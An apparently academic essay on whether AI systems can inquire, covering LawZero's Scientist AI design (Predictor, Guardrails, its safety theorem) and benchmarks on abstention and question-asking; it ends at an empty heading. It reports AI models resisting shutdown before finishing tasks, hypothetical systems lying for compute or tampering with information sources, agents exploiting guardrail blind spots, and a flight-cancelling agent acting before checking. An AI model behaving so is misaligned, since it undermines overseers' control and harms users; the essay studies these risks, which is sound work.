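The most promising reply is that a machine doesn't need anything like a human feeling of curiosity to inquire. According to Guilielmo, questioning attitudes start an inquiry and guide it. If a state in a machine does both, it seems arbitrary to deny that the machine inquires.

Rosa describes how such a state might work. Suppose a medical program is asked whether a patient has a certain disease. It searches its stored information for premises that would imply an answer and finds none. If it then stores the question itself as part of its model of the world, Rosa is willing to call the program uncertain, without first settling whether it is conscious or has a mind.

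Rosa requires that the state not only be stored but also have the effects that uncertainty has in the system as a whole. Suppose a network gives a proposition a probability of 0.85, but the larger system treats everything above 0.8 as true. Rosa concludes that the larger system is not uncertain, because it reasons and acts as if it were sure. Similarly, a list of questions that never affected anything would not make the searcher an inquirer. Its list counts because an unanswered question on it causes the camera to turn until the question is answered.

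A machine that asks questions is not necessarily inquiring. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) uses "model curiosity" for a chatbot's asking of questions that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions and alternatives. This is useful to measure, but Friedman's detective Morse also asks witnesses good questions while investigating a murder that he knows he committed, and he is only going through the motions. The same is true in another version of the story, where Morse wrongly believes he is the murderer because an enemy has planted false memories in his mind. To find out whether a chatbot differs from Morse, one would have to see how it uses the answers.

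This reply shows that a machine could inquire, but not that a belief-only system could, because such a system has no state that starts and guides a search. The reply therefore supports step 1, if "interrogative attitude" covers such states.

Whether it also supports step 2 depends on how the state guides the search. A camera might follow a single fixed rule and turn towards whichever shelf the system is least sure about. Brainard points out in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that houseplants grow towards a window neither by accident nor intentionally, and the camera may turn in the same way. If the lamp over aisle nine failed, the camera would keep pointing into the dark. A different system might predict how much it would learn from each available act, and then switch on another lamp or message the librarian. That system would be choosing acts in order to get an answer, which is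 what it means to be goal-directed.

The likeliest examples of inquiry without goals are therefore simple systems like the fixed-rule camera, which Drucker's account of wondering allows for. But such a system stops as soon as its one method fails, and the changes that would make it a better inquirer would also make it more clearly goal-directed. No sharp line separates a reflex from a search, so people can reasonably disagree about where inquiry begins.

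### Answering every question and asking none

A system can be useful to science without inquiring. Ines can ask the recorder whether the book is on the shelf, but also which observation she would learn the most from. A biologist could ask a better-informed system which of fifty experiments to run, what each would probably show and when further experiments would no longer be worth running. Together, the answers would make up a research plan, though the system would not have pursued any part of it.

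Brainard gives AlphaFold as an example of valuable work done without curiosity. AlphaFold is an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. She quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who objected in 2020 that AlphaFold does not explain how the protein folds. His objection concerns the difference between predicting and explaining, which is separate from the difference between answering and inquiring. Even if a later system could explain folding perfectly to anyone who asked, the person asking would still be the one inquiring.

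An inquirer doesn't have to choose the question. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity notes that the open mathematical problems AI had solved were posed by people, a great many of them by one mathematician, Paul Erdős. That doesn't show that the AI systems failed to inquire. A mathematician who spends a year on one of Erdős's problems is inquiring, and a program might be too, if the problem determined which approaches it tried and when it abandoned them.

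Someone could also build an inquirer around the recorder without changing the recorder. Suppose a short program queries it every minute about which observation would best answer the questions on a list, then points the camera accordingly. The recorder still only answers queries, but the recorder, program and camera together do everything the searcher does. Rosa assigns uncertainty by looking at how a state works in the whole system. A similar approach would count the whole system as inquiring and the recorder as a part that serves the inquiry. A product built around a predictor could therefore have goals even if the predictor has none.

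People who rely on such a system might lose something even if its answers were perfect. Bud can learn whatever he likes by asking his device, and because this is the quickest and most reliable way to get an answer, he is an excellent inquirer by the standards of efficiency. Friedman still thinks that his life goes badly, because he never reasons anything through, looks around for himself or asks a friend a question. She argues that inquiring is valuable in itself as well as for the answers it produces, and that these two kinds of value can favour different methods. Because her argument concerns how well human lives go, it gives a laboratory no reason to refuse good answers, but it may give scientists a reason to go on working some things out for themselves.

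### Claims about actual AI

Brainard argues that AI models lack both agency and curiosity, so they are not creative in the way people are. She had ChatGPT write a sonnet in praise of cheese. If the sonnet were an exercise of agency, she says, it would reveal something about what ChatGPT values, but nobody should conclude from it that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. She takes curiosity to be a motivation to pursue things such as knowledge and understanding. She considers the objection that a model inherits preferences from its programmers and from the people who wrote its training data, but replies that these preferences do not matter to the model, which pursues nothing unless someone tells it to.

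Brainard also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but this is weak evidence, since its developers could have trained it to say so whether or not it was true. Her other argument is better, but it doesn't show that the model cannot inquire. The disenchanted scientist also works only on her employer's question, yet she inquires. Brainard may be right that nothing matters to a chatbot even if the chatbot can pursue a question once someone has asked it.

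Her conclusions apply to the chatbots publicly available in the summer of 2023, and she doesn't claim that machines could never be curious. Those chatbots differ from a belief-only system because their developers trained them to hold conversations and follow instructions as well as to predict text.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take nearly the opposite view. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands someone who asks for the capital of France. They then argue that mental capacities are connected in ways that show it has the others too, including beliefs, desires and goals. In particular, they argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. They also criticise people who say that a language model is "just" autocomplete. It may well be autocomplete, but it doesn't follow that it is nothing more, just as it doesn't follow that Michael Jordan is only a basketball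 player because he is one.

If mental capacities were connected closely enough, nothing could have beliefs without also having goals, so a belief-only system could not exist. But evidence from ChatGPT can't establish this. Cappelen and Dever begin with a system that takes part in conversations, and it is easier to see why a system that answers people would need goals than why one that only assigns probabilities would. Their argument that ChatGPT has goals also starts from the claim that it literally understands the question about France, so the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that claim.

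In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of this debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against inferring what a model does from its training objective. People conclude that language models do nothing but predict text, because developers first train them to do that. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy", since a training objective shapes a system without fully describing it. The warning also applies to a system trained only to form accurate beliefs. Training might produce a system that has only beliefs, or one that also has an internal state that works like a question and guides a search. Millière and Buckner recommend careful behavioural experiments, as well as studies that alter a model's internal states to see which of them cause its behaviour.

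Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, write about systems much less like the recorder. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals, such as gaining information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes what others know. They say language models increasingly work this way, and they expect future agents to design and run experiments and test new hypotheses.

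If Marchal and colleagues are right, some machines already do much of what inquirers do. Marchal and colleagues are concerned with the effects of what these machines do, so they leave open whether the machines have justified beliefs. The agents they describe have goals by definition and may or may not have beliefs, but a belief-only system has no goals. Evidence that those agents inquire would therefore not count against the argument that a belief-only system does not inquire.

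## How the Scientist AI design divides up the work of inquiry

A system that only estimates probabilities can take part in an inquiry if something else asks the questions and acts on the answers. LawZero's Scientist AI is a plan to build science around such a system. Its designers want one component that has no preference about what happens, and they assign the rest of the work to other software or to people.

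Three papers describe the design, each with different names for its two parts. In all three, one part proposes ideas and the other estimates how probable they are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "world model" that generates theories and an "inference machine" that uses those theories to answer questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from March, called the two parts the generator and the estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from that summer, renamed them the Explainer and the Predictor and added a mathematical argument for safety.

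### Claims, facts and probabilities

Suppose Marta, a biologist, wants to know why the trout in a lake are dying. A factory upstream has published a report saying that its waste water is harmless. Training an ordinary language model on this report teaches it to produce similar sentences. LawZero would first turn the sentence into a record that the factory made the claim, with the source and date, which is true even if the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this step *epistemic contextualization*. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs enter the training data as plain facts. If a thousand websites copied the factory's claim, the Predictor would learn about the websites but not necessarily about the water.

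The Predictor takes a query of the form "given x, how probable is y?" and returns a number. LawZero wants to train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a preference for simpler theories and updating on a fixed body of data. The Explainer suggests statements that might help explain the subject of the query, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. When a query involves a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to estimate how likely it is that the waste water is harmless, and also consider other explanations of the report, such as that the factory fears a fine. For a hard query, the system can draw several sets of suggestions and average the answers. The suggestions help the Predictor in much the same way that a sketch of a proof helps a mathematician judge whether a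 conjecture is true.

The *Scaffold* is the outer code that passes queries to the Predictor, may call other tools and controls what gets released. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. A Predictor used in this way is called a *Guardrail*. LawZero also wants to use Guardrails to check the actions that other AI agents propose.

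Contextualization is the least developed part of the plan. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that a network can learn to distinguish "this is true" from "people say this" on subjects where its training data contain almost nothing but claims. They suggest testing this assumption with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

### What training may not reward

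Suppose the Predictor estimates a 70 percent chance that the lake will have no trout by June. The council reads this and pumps air into the water, and the trout survive. If developers scored the Predictor on what happened after its forecast, they could train it toward self-fulfilling forecasts. Under consequence invariance, training may reward only how well the Predictor fits the fixed data, and developers may not choose between versions by how their forecasts turned out after release. They can still add the trout's survival, as one more record, to a larger dataset for a later training run.

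The Predictor still has to learn that forecasts have effects, so during training it answers hypothetical questions, such as how likely the trout would be to survive if the system published a forecast of 70 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

LawZero calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A classifier that simply fits its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers give one class double weight. Giving a question more weight creates no preference between outcomes if the weight is the same whatever the answer. LawZero's designers use this when they require training to give enough weight to questions about harm.

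Bengio and colleagues also state consequence invariance as a symmetry. Roughly, if someone relabelled equally probable futures, training should treat the relabelled Predictor as it treated the original. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it could steer towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

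That gap matters for inquiry because someone who glues a coin to a tray to be sure how it will lie may not care which side is up. A rule against favouring heads over tails would not stop them. LawZero has to rely on the simpler rule that training never rewards the effects of answers to keep a Predictor from learning to make the world predictable in this way.

### What the safety theorem covers

Training could still produce a Predictor with a hidden goal by accident. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argued informally that this is unlikely, because training favours short theories and a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered.

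The 2026 theorem concerns Predictors that are dangerous even behind a Guardrail. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by their distance from the ideal Predictor, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained network is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

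The proof is short because it assumes C exists and then averages over the bands. The argument depends on C and R being small. To show why R might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments about each of them. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. C should be small because nothing in training favours harm.

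Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. A network that misjudges one conversation is likely to misjudge similar ones, so one bad generalisation could cause thousands of errors at once. No one can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one band, but failing to find any would not establish it. Random initialisation almost never produces an accurate network, so the networks that matter most are the hardest to sample. The harmlessness of typical random networks is therefore little evidence that the rare accurate ones are harmless.

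The theorem is about hidden goals in a single Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of one. The wider argument also assumes that an ideal Predictor behind the same Guardrail would be safe enough, which depends on whether the data reveal the relevant dangers. LawZero's statement announcing the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

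### Who does what

| Stage of Marta's inquiry | Who or what carries it out | What the Predictor contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the question | Marta | Nothing, until she asks |
| Proposing hypotheses | The Explainer, or Marta | A probability for each |
| Choosing an experiment | Marta, or a separate experiment generator | The probabilities needed to compare experiments |
| Acting | Marta, or the Scaffold | Forecasts of what each act would lead to |
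| Settling | Marta, or a threshold that people have set | A probability, which may stay near the middle |

Fornasiere and colleagues admit that the estimator alone "lacks many affordances required for scientific inquiry". It can't generate hypotheses, question explanations or combine them into a single account, and it can't come up with insightful questions or identify meaningless ones. They assign this work to the generator.

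The later paper's Explainer does only part of that work. It starts from a query and proposes statements that might explain the answer. If Marta asks why the trout are dying, it may suggest that algae have used up the oxygen, which raises the smaller question of whether they have. But it won't notice an unexplained drop in the trout population and ask about it unprompted. Marta's original question still has to come from her or from code written to look for questions. The designers ask questions too, since they choose the queries the Predictor is trained on.

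Settling a question also happens outside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe a classifier that uses two thresholds to turn probabilities into "True", "False" or "Unknown". Whoever sets the thresholds decides when the system treats a question as closed. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries, so it has no list of open questions to return to.

### Two theories and no deciding experiment

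Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the system's lack of curiosity with two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment to decide between them, but the Scientist AI, they write, "rests in that ambiguity and averages across both possibilities".

A system can be neutral between two theories and still be confident about something they both predict. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 each to theory A, that pesticide is killing Marta's trout, and theory B, that they lack oxygen. Marta could put some trout in a tank of lake water after filtering out the pesticide but without adding oxygen. They would have a 90 percent chance of surviving if A is true and a 10 percent chance if B is true. If asked whether they would survive, the system would average these and answer 0.5. If asked whether they would recover in clean, well-aerated water,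 it might answer 0.95, because both theories predict that they would.

Averaging also helps with safety. Suppose A implies a 40 percent chance that the lake will make swimmers ill, and B implies 2 percent. A system that had settled on B would report 2 percent, whereas the Scientist AI reports 21 percent, which might be high enough for a Guardrail to block advice to swim there.

Marta begins with one bit of uncertainty about which theory is true, and she can expect the tank experiment to remove about 0.53 bits of it. If both theories predict the same count of dead trout, she can expect counting them again to remove none. The Predictor can supply the probabilities for this calculation, but it has no tendency to prefer the tank experiment.

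Whether the Predictor has suspended judgment depends on what suspended judgment is. On Jane Friedman's view it has not, because it does not ask anything. It doesn't fit Wagner's examples well either. Agnes gave up on her question because she thought no evidence could settle it, whereas the Predictor may estimate that the tank would very probably settle Marta's question and still do nothing. Nor is it waiting for more evidence, as Wagner's juror was, although it will raise the probability of A to 0.9 if Marta adds to her query that the filtered trout survived. Sextus's sceptics suspended judgment and went on investigating, but the Predictor at most suspends judgment.

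Fornasiere and colleagues add that users have no way to give the system a drive to resolve its uncertainty. That may be true of the estimator, but it is not true of every system LawZero plans. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had already described a separate program that suggests the most informative experiments. To train it, they would repeatedly draw an experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory makes likely, then compare the outcome's probability under that theory with its overall probability. Averaged over many draws, this comparison measures how much an experiment would reveal. The program would suggest informative experiments more often, a Guardrail would screen out harmful ones, and people would carry out or simulate the rest. Given Marta's two theories, the program would favour the tank.

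### Whether the Explainer wonders

The Explainer supplies part of what the Predictor lacks. When Marta asks about the trout, the Explainer proposes answers and the Predictor weighs them. Training has shaped both to make the final estimate more accurate. By Drucker's definition, they wonder together for as long as the query lasts, and they also do roughly what Rosa calls armchair inquiry.

This need not involve a goal as LawZero defines the term. The Explainer favours suggestions that help explain the data, which is not a preference about what happens to the lake. It could follow a single fixed rule, as the library camera did.

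Fornasiere and colleagues think they can allow the Explainer more freedom than the Predictor. The Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. But neutral evaluation can still go wrong if the arguments are one-sided. If the Explainer never generated the pesticide hypothesis, the Predictor could evaluate every suggestion without bias and still produce a misleading average. Training should penalise omissions that make predictions worse. The possible explanations for a claim must also include that the claim is true, which helps if someone has already blamed the pesticide but not if nobody has thought of the hypothesis.

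### Whether the Scaffold inquires

The Scaffold can fully restore goal-directed inquiry, as the short program did when it pointed the library camera for the recorder. It could keep sending a drone to take whichever measurement would, by the Predictor's estimates, reveal most about the trout, until the probability of one explanation passed 0.95. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system may be an agent and want its goals written in code that people can read.

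The Scientist AI design limits the Scaffold's use of tools such as search engines and simulators. The Scaffold may use them only to bring the answer to the current query closer to the ideal one. Their results may enter the Predictor only as information to condition on, and training must not teach the Predictor to steer the world through tool calls. If another component learns which tools to use, the developers should define its success as reducing the Predictor's error, not as having effects in the world.

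Such a component would have the goal of answering a question well. It would also have *learned* how to pursue that goal, so people could read the definition of success in the code but not the methods it had found. The distinction between visible goals in the code and hidden goals in the network is clearest when the Scaffold consists of simple, fixed instructions.

### How dangerous one question can be

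LawZero's main fear is that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power. For example, an agent trying to find out why the trout are dying would fail if someone switched it off first, and more computers and sensors would help it succeed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio gave the example of a system trained to make good predictions for ever. He said it might lie to get more computing power, or start a war because the world would be much easier to predict if people killed each other.

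Unlike that goal, a goal confined to one question ends when the agent has an answer, so resources that would take years to acquire are usually of no use. It also doesn't require the agent to care about future questions. And if the question is why the trout have *already* died, the agent can't make its preferred answer true by changing the lake. Carr's observationalism would extend this protection to questions about the future by counting only facts that the inquirer can't affect.

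These differences reduce the danger but do not remove it. Evidence rarely makes anything certain, so an agent that wants to be as sure as possible always has a reason to run another test. A difficult question may take decades and enormous resources. An agent may also interfere with the signals it uses to judge whether it has succeeded. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and they suggest ruling out such experiments in advance. Some direct evidence also suggests that a small goal can cause trouble. In experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), cited in the safety paper, some leading language models resisted shutdown when they had not finished a task.

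The danger therefore depends less on whether a system has a goal than on what it may do to pursue the goal and when it must stop. An experiment generator that ranks fifty proposals and then halts has an epistemic goal only in a thin sense, and can do little to achieve it. A Scaffold that operates drones until it reaches 99.9 percent confidence is closer to what LawZero fears. LawZero's account of agency allows for this, since it treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on goals, intelligence and available actions.

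### Old dangers by another route

Many critics think that the dangers of agents will return as soon as people use the system. If someone asks how to cure a disease, the best answer may be a plan, and one step may be to build a powerful agent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a simpler version of this worry, that anyone could ask the Predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out and ask again. Bengio and colleagues had described this way of turning the Predictor into an agent in 2025 and proposed Guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent it. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking how agents behave, which would block a request to predict what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

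Bengio now proposes to make the conversion deliberately. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the Guardrail is a capable agent built on the Predictor. For each possible action, the system would estimate the probability that it both achieves the user's goal and keeps people safe, and choose actions accordingly. A clever agent might find actions that its Guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. To prevent this, Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and judge harm, and training it not to exploit cases where its estimates of harm are unreliable. He believes that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety can be extended to this agent.

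The published theorem does not cover that extension. It concerns a fixed dataset, and the safety argument assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the Predictor towards harm. But an agent that inquires by choosing its own experiments also helps to choose the data for its successor. Even if training never rewarded it for that influence, the designers would have to show that its choices did not gradually distort what later versions learned.

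*AI Safety* (2026) presents the Predictor as one safeguard among several. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor can forecast the consequences, but the organisation still needs independent checks and controls over the whole system. It seems right to read the theorem the same way, since other safeguards have to address misuse and agents.

### When several answers would be right

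In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Some questions don't have a single correct answer, because the answer affects the outcome. Suppose depositors trust the Scientist AI. If it publishes a 5 percent chance that a bank will fail this month, they stay calm and the chance is 5 percent. If it publishes 90 percent, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. An oracle with a hidden preference could choose the forecast that suited it.

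LawZero's solution is to ask the Predictor two separate questions: how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 5 percent, and how likely if it published 90 percent. Each question has one answer. *Safety from Honesty* leaves the choice between the two forecasts to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which deals with oracles that have several self-consistent answers, also traces the multiplicity to the Scaffold rather than the Predictor.

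This makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to make it. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by publishing the forecast that commits the least about the future. The July version of the safety paper allows the Scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here would be 5 percent. That is surely the better forecast for the depositors, but the Scaffold would be choosing between two accurate answers by their effects. Users would need to know that the system's published forecasts can reflect a goal even if its Predictor has none.

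### Falling behind and arriving late

Another criticism is that a system that never acts will be bad at science. Observations alone often can't show whether one thing causes another. If trout die where pesticide levels are high, the pesticide may be killing them, or the farms that release it may also release fertiliser, which feeds algae that use up the oxygen. People usually find out by intervening, and AI agents that run their own experiments could learn faster than a system that relies on others to run them.

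Bengio replies that making the best prediction from the available information is a different task from deciding what information to get next. The Predictor does only the first, but its probabilities can guide the second. It can also learn from interventions without performing any, by using records of what people and other agents did and what happened afterwards. This is a good reply for questions on which someone has already intervened. But when two theories fit every past experiment equally well, someone has to run a new experiment, and progress depends on how quickly people or the Scaffold can do so. A system that leaves this work to people will probably be slower at science that depends on many rapid experiments, which is one reason LawZero wants a safe agent as well.

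Wiblin also asked whether the Scientist AI might come too late, since AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on agents. LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars from philanthropy, though Bengio expected much more from governments. Bengio replied that LawZero can reuse the companies' network designs and most of their data, so training a Scientist AI should cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. Companies that used one to monitor an equally large agent would pay roughly twice as much. Bengio would not accept even a 1 percent chance of human extinction, and he thinks not trying the approach would be irrational.

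If time is short, Bengio plans to start with a weaker version. LawZero could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data and offer it as a Guardrail, which might give researchers time to build something better. But Bengio says the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so LawZero would have to rely on tests to show that the early version works.

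## What current AI research systems show about asking and suspending judgment

Researchers test language models on things that inquirers do, such as withholding an answer, asking for a missing fact, judging ideas and carrying out a whole project. Nearly all of these models are chatbots or agents trained to perform tasks, and none of them is a belief-only system.

### Declining to answer

Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. The chatbot cannot work out the dose without the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use an example like this to show why models need to *abstain*, or decline to give a definite answer. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Larger models abstained hardly any better than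 smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than versions without it. They often made up the missing facts, even when their written reasoning included doubts.

Abstaining covers several responses that philosophers distinguish. Someone who says that nobody knows the answer may have suspended judgment. Someone who is asked the colour of Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari and points out that he didn't have one has rejected the question, which Friedman doesn't count as suspending judgment. The question about the dog has an answer, and the natural response is to ask what she weighs. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) offers some experimental support for separating such cases. Many methods make a model abstain when it is uncertain about the answer it has produced, but this uncertainty doesn't capture whether the question has an answer at all.

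More recent models still have trouble noticing when none of the offered answers is right. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 194 multiple-choice questions from published research on the Arctic. One version of each question included the right answer among four options, and the other replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions also offered the option "I abstain from answering". Eight models answered each version three times.

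When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (from 63.0 to 74.1 percent) and Claude Fable 5.1 (from 36.1 to 46.9 percent).

Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake when the right answer is on the list, but anyone who doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain whether or not it is listed. The published figures imply that when the list included the right answer and Astra chose one, it was right about 92 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained. Astra may know more about the Arctic, but abstaining may also have prevented many errors.

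Astra's results are harder to excuse on the version without the right answer. Astra had picked the right answer about 34 percent of the time when it was available, so if it had always noticed when that answer was missing, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points rather than 11. Astra seems to have often settled for the best option left. However, some of the questions may be faulty, because AI models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

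The words "I don't know" are weak evidence of suspended judgment. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained it to output exactly those words in a fixed format, so that a program could detect them by matching the text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. On Rosa's account, that internal state would count as doubt only if it had the right effects in the system as a whole, and these models answer as if the problem were solvable.

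For an agent, abstaining can mean not acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a broken tool or conflicting records, so that the agent should complete one but refuse the other or ask for clarification. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models got fewer than half. A model's skill at completing tasks was only weakly related to its skill at recognizing when not to act.

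In one kind of failure, an agent was told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. It cancelled first, then reported that no suitable seat existed. Its final report may have fitted the evidence, so it may not have broken any norm of belief. But it should have looked for a seat before cancelling, which is a matter of how to inquire.

### Asking for the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify the question they need to ask. Each problem, in mathematics, logic or planning, is missing one necessary fact, and the model must choose from a list the question that would supply it. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model needs to ask how many she started with to work out how many she has now. The best models chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time in mathematics but no more than 50 percent in logic and planning.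 The logic scores hardly changed when Li and colleagues counted only problems that a model could solve when given the missing fact. A model that can use a fact to solve a problem may therefore still fail to identify that fact as the one it needs.

A simple search program did much better than the models. By following chains of rules up to ten steps long, it chose the right question for 99.8 percent of the logic problems and 93.9 percent of the planning problems. This doesn't show that the program was curious, because a system can work out which question on a list is the right one without wanting to know the answer to that question.

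Most inquiries need more than one question. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems in which a model might need several facts and had to decide when it had enough. Suppose a model knows only that an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It could ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. If the animal is a turtle, the model may need all three answers.

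In the logic problems, models wrongly judged an incomplete problem complete only 0.6 percent of the time, but they underestimated how much was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, they guessed too few more than four times as often as too many. No model identified exactly the right pair of facts more than 40 percent of the time, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. When they could ask questions one at a time, they often stopped too early.

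A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, the success rate for runs in which only the second question was useful was within five percentage points of the rate for runs that started well. Models were also more likely to succeed if their early written reasoning mentioned the particular facts they needed, while general remarks that information was missing made almost no difference. This fits the view that inquiry needs a question to guide it, since someone who knows only that they are ignorant doesn't yet know where to look. The link between written reasoning and success is only a correlation, though, and written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answers.

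Huang and colleagues score a model's search separately from its final answer, because a model can be right without having found anything out. In an earlier medical test, one model answered 60 to 70 percent of cases correctly from the incomplete information it started with. A model can also ask good questions and still draw the wrong conclusion. When different models read the same completed game of Twenty Questions, some were much better than others at naming the object. Guilielmo's distinction between gathering evidence and evaluating it therefore applies to machines.

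These tests prompt a model to look for missing information, so they measure an ability that models may rarely use unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analyses 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and finds that more than half lacked important information. Models of various sizes asked for clarification in fewer than 11 percent of those cases, and larger models did not clearly do better. The recorder in the library, which never turned its camera, was an extreme case of failing to seek information. The cause may be more ordinary in a chatbot, whose developers may have rewarded it for answering straight away.

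### Judging ideas

Researchers also have to decide which questions and methods are worth their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

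Another researcher would prefer the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Almost all the models were statistically close to guessing, although with so few pairs each score could be off by about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

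The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The experts agreed only 53 percent of the time before their discussions. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research prompts. Baig and colleagues suggest that when two proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, though a proposal that answers its prompt closely can still be a poor use of a year.

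The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch's October test gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that the tasks included planning research projects, and that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

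Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a further round of testing from November. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's staff chose the tasks and graded the results by hand, so the test shows how well models handle questions that other people consider important.

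Another of Epoch's tests used experimental results instead of expert opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that had to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch compared their methods with one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best methods achieved at most 15 percent of the published method's improvement.

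### Carrying out a whole project

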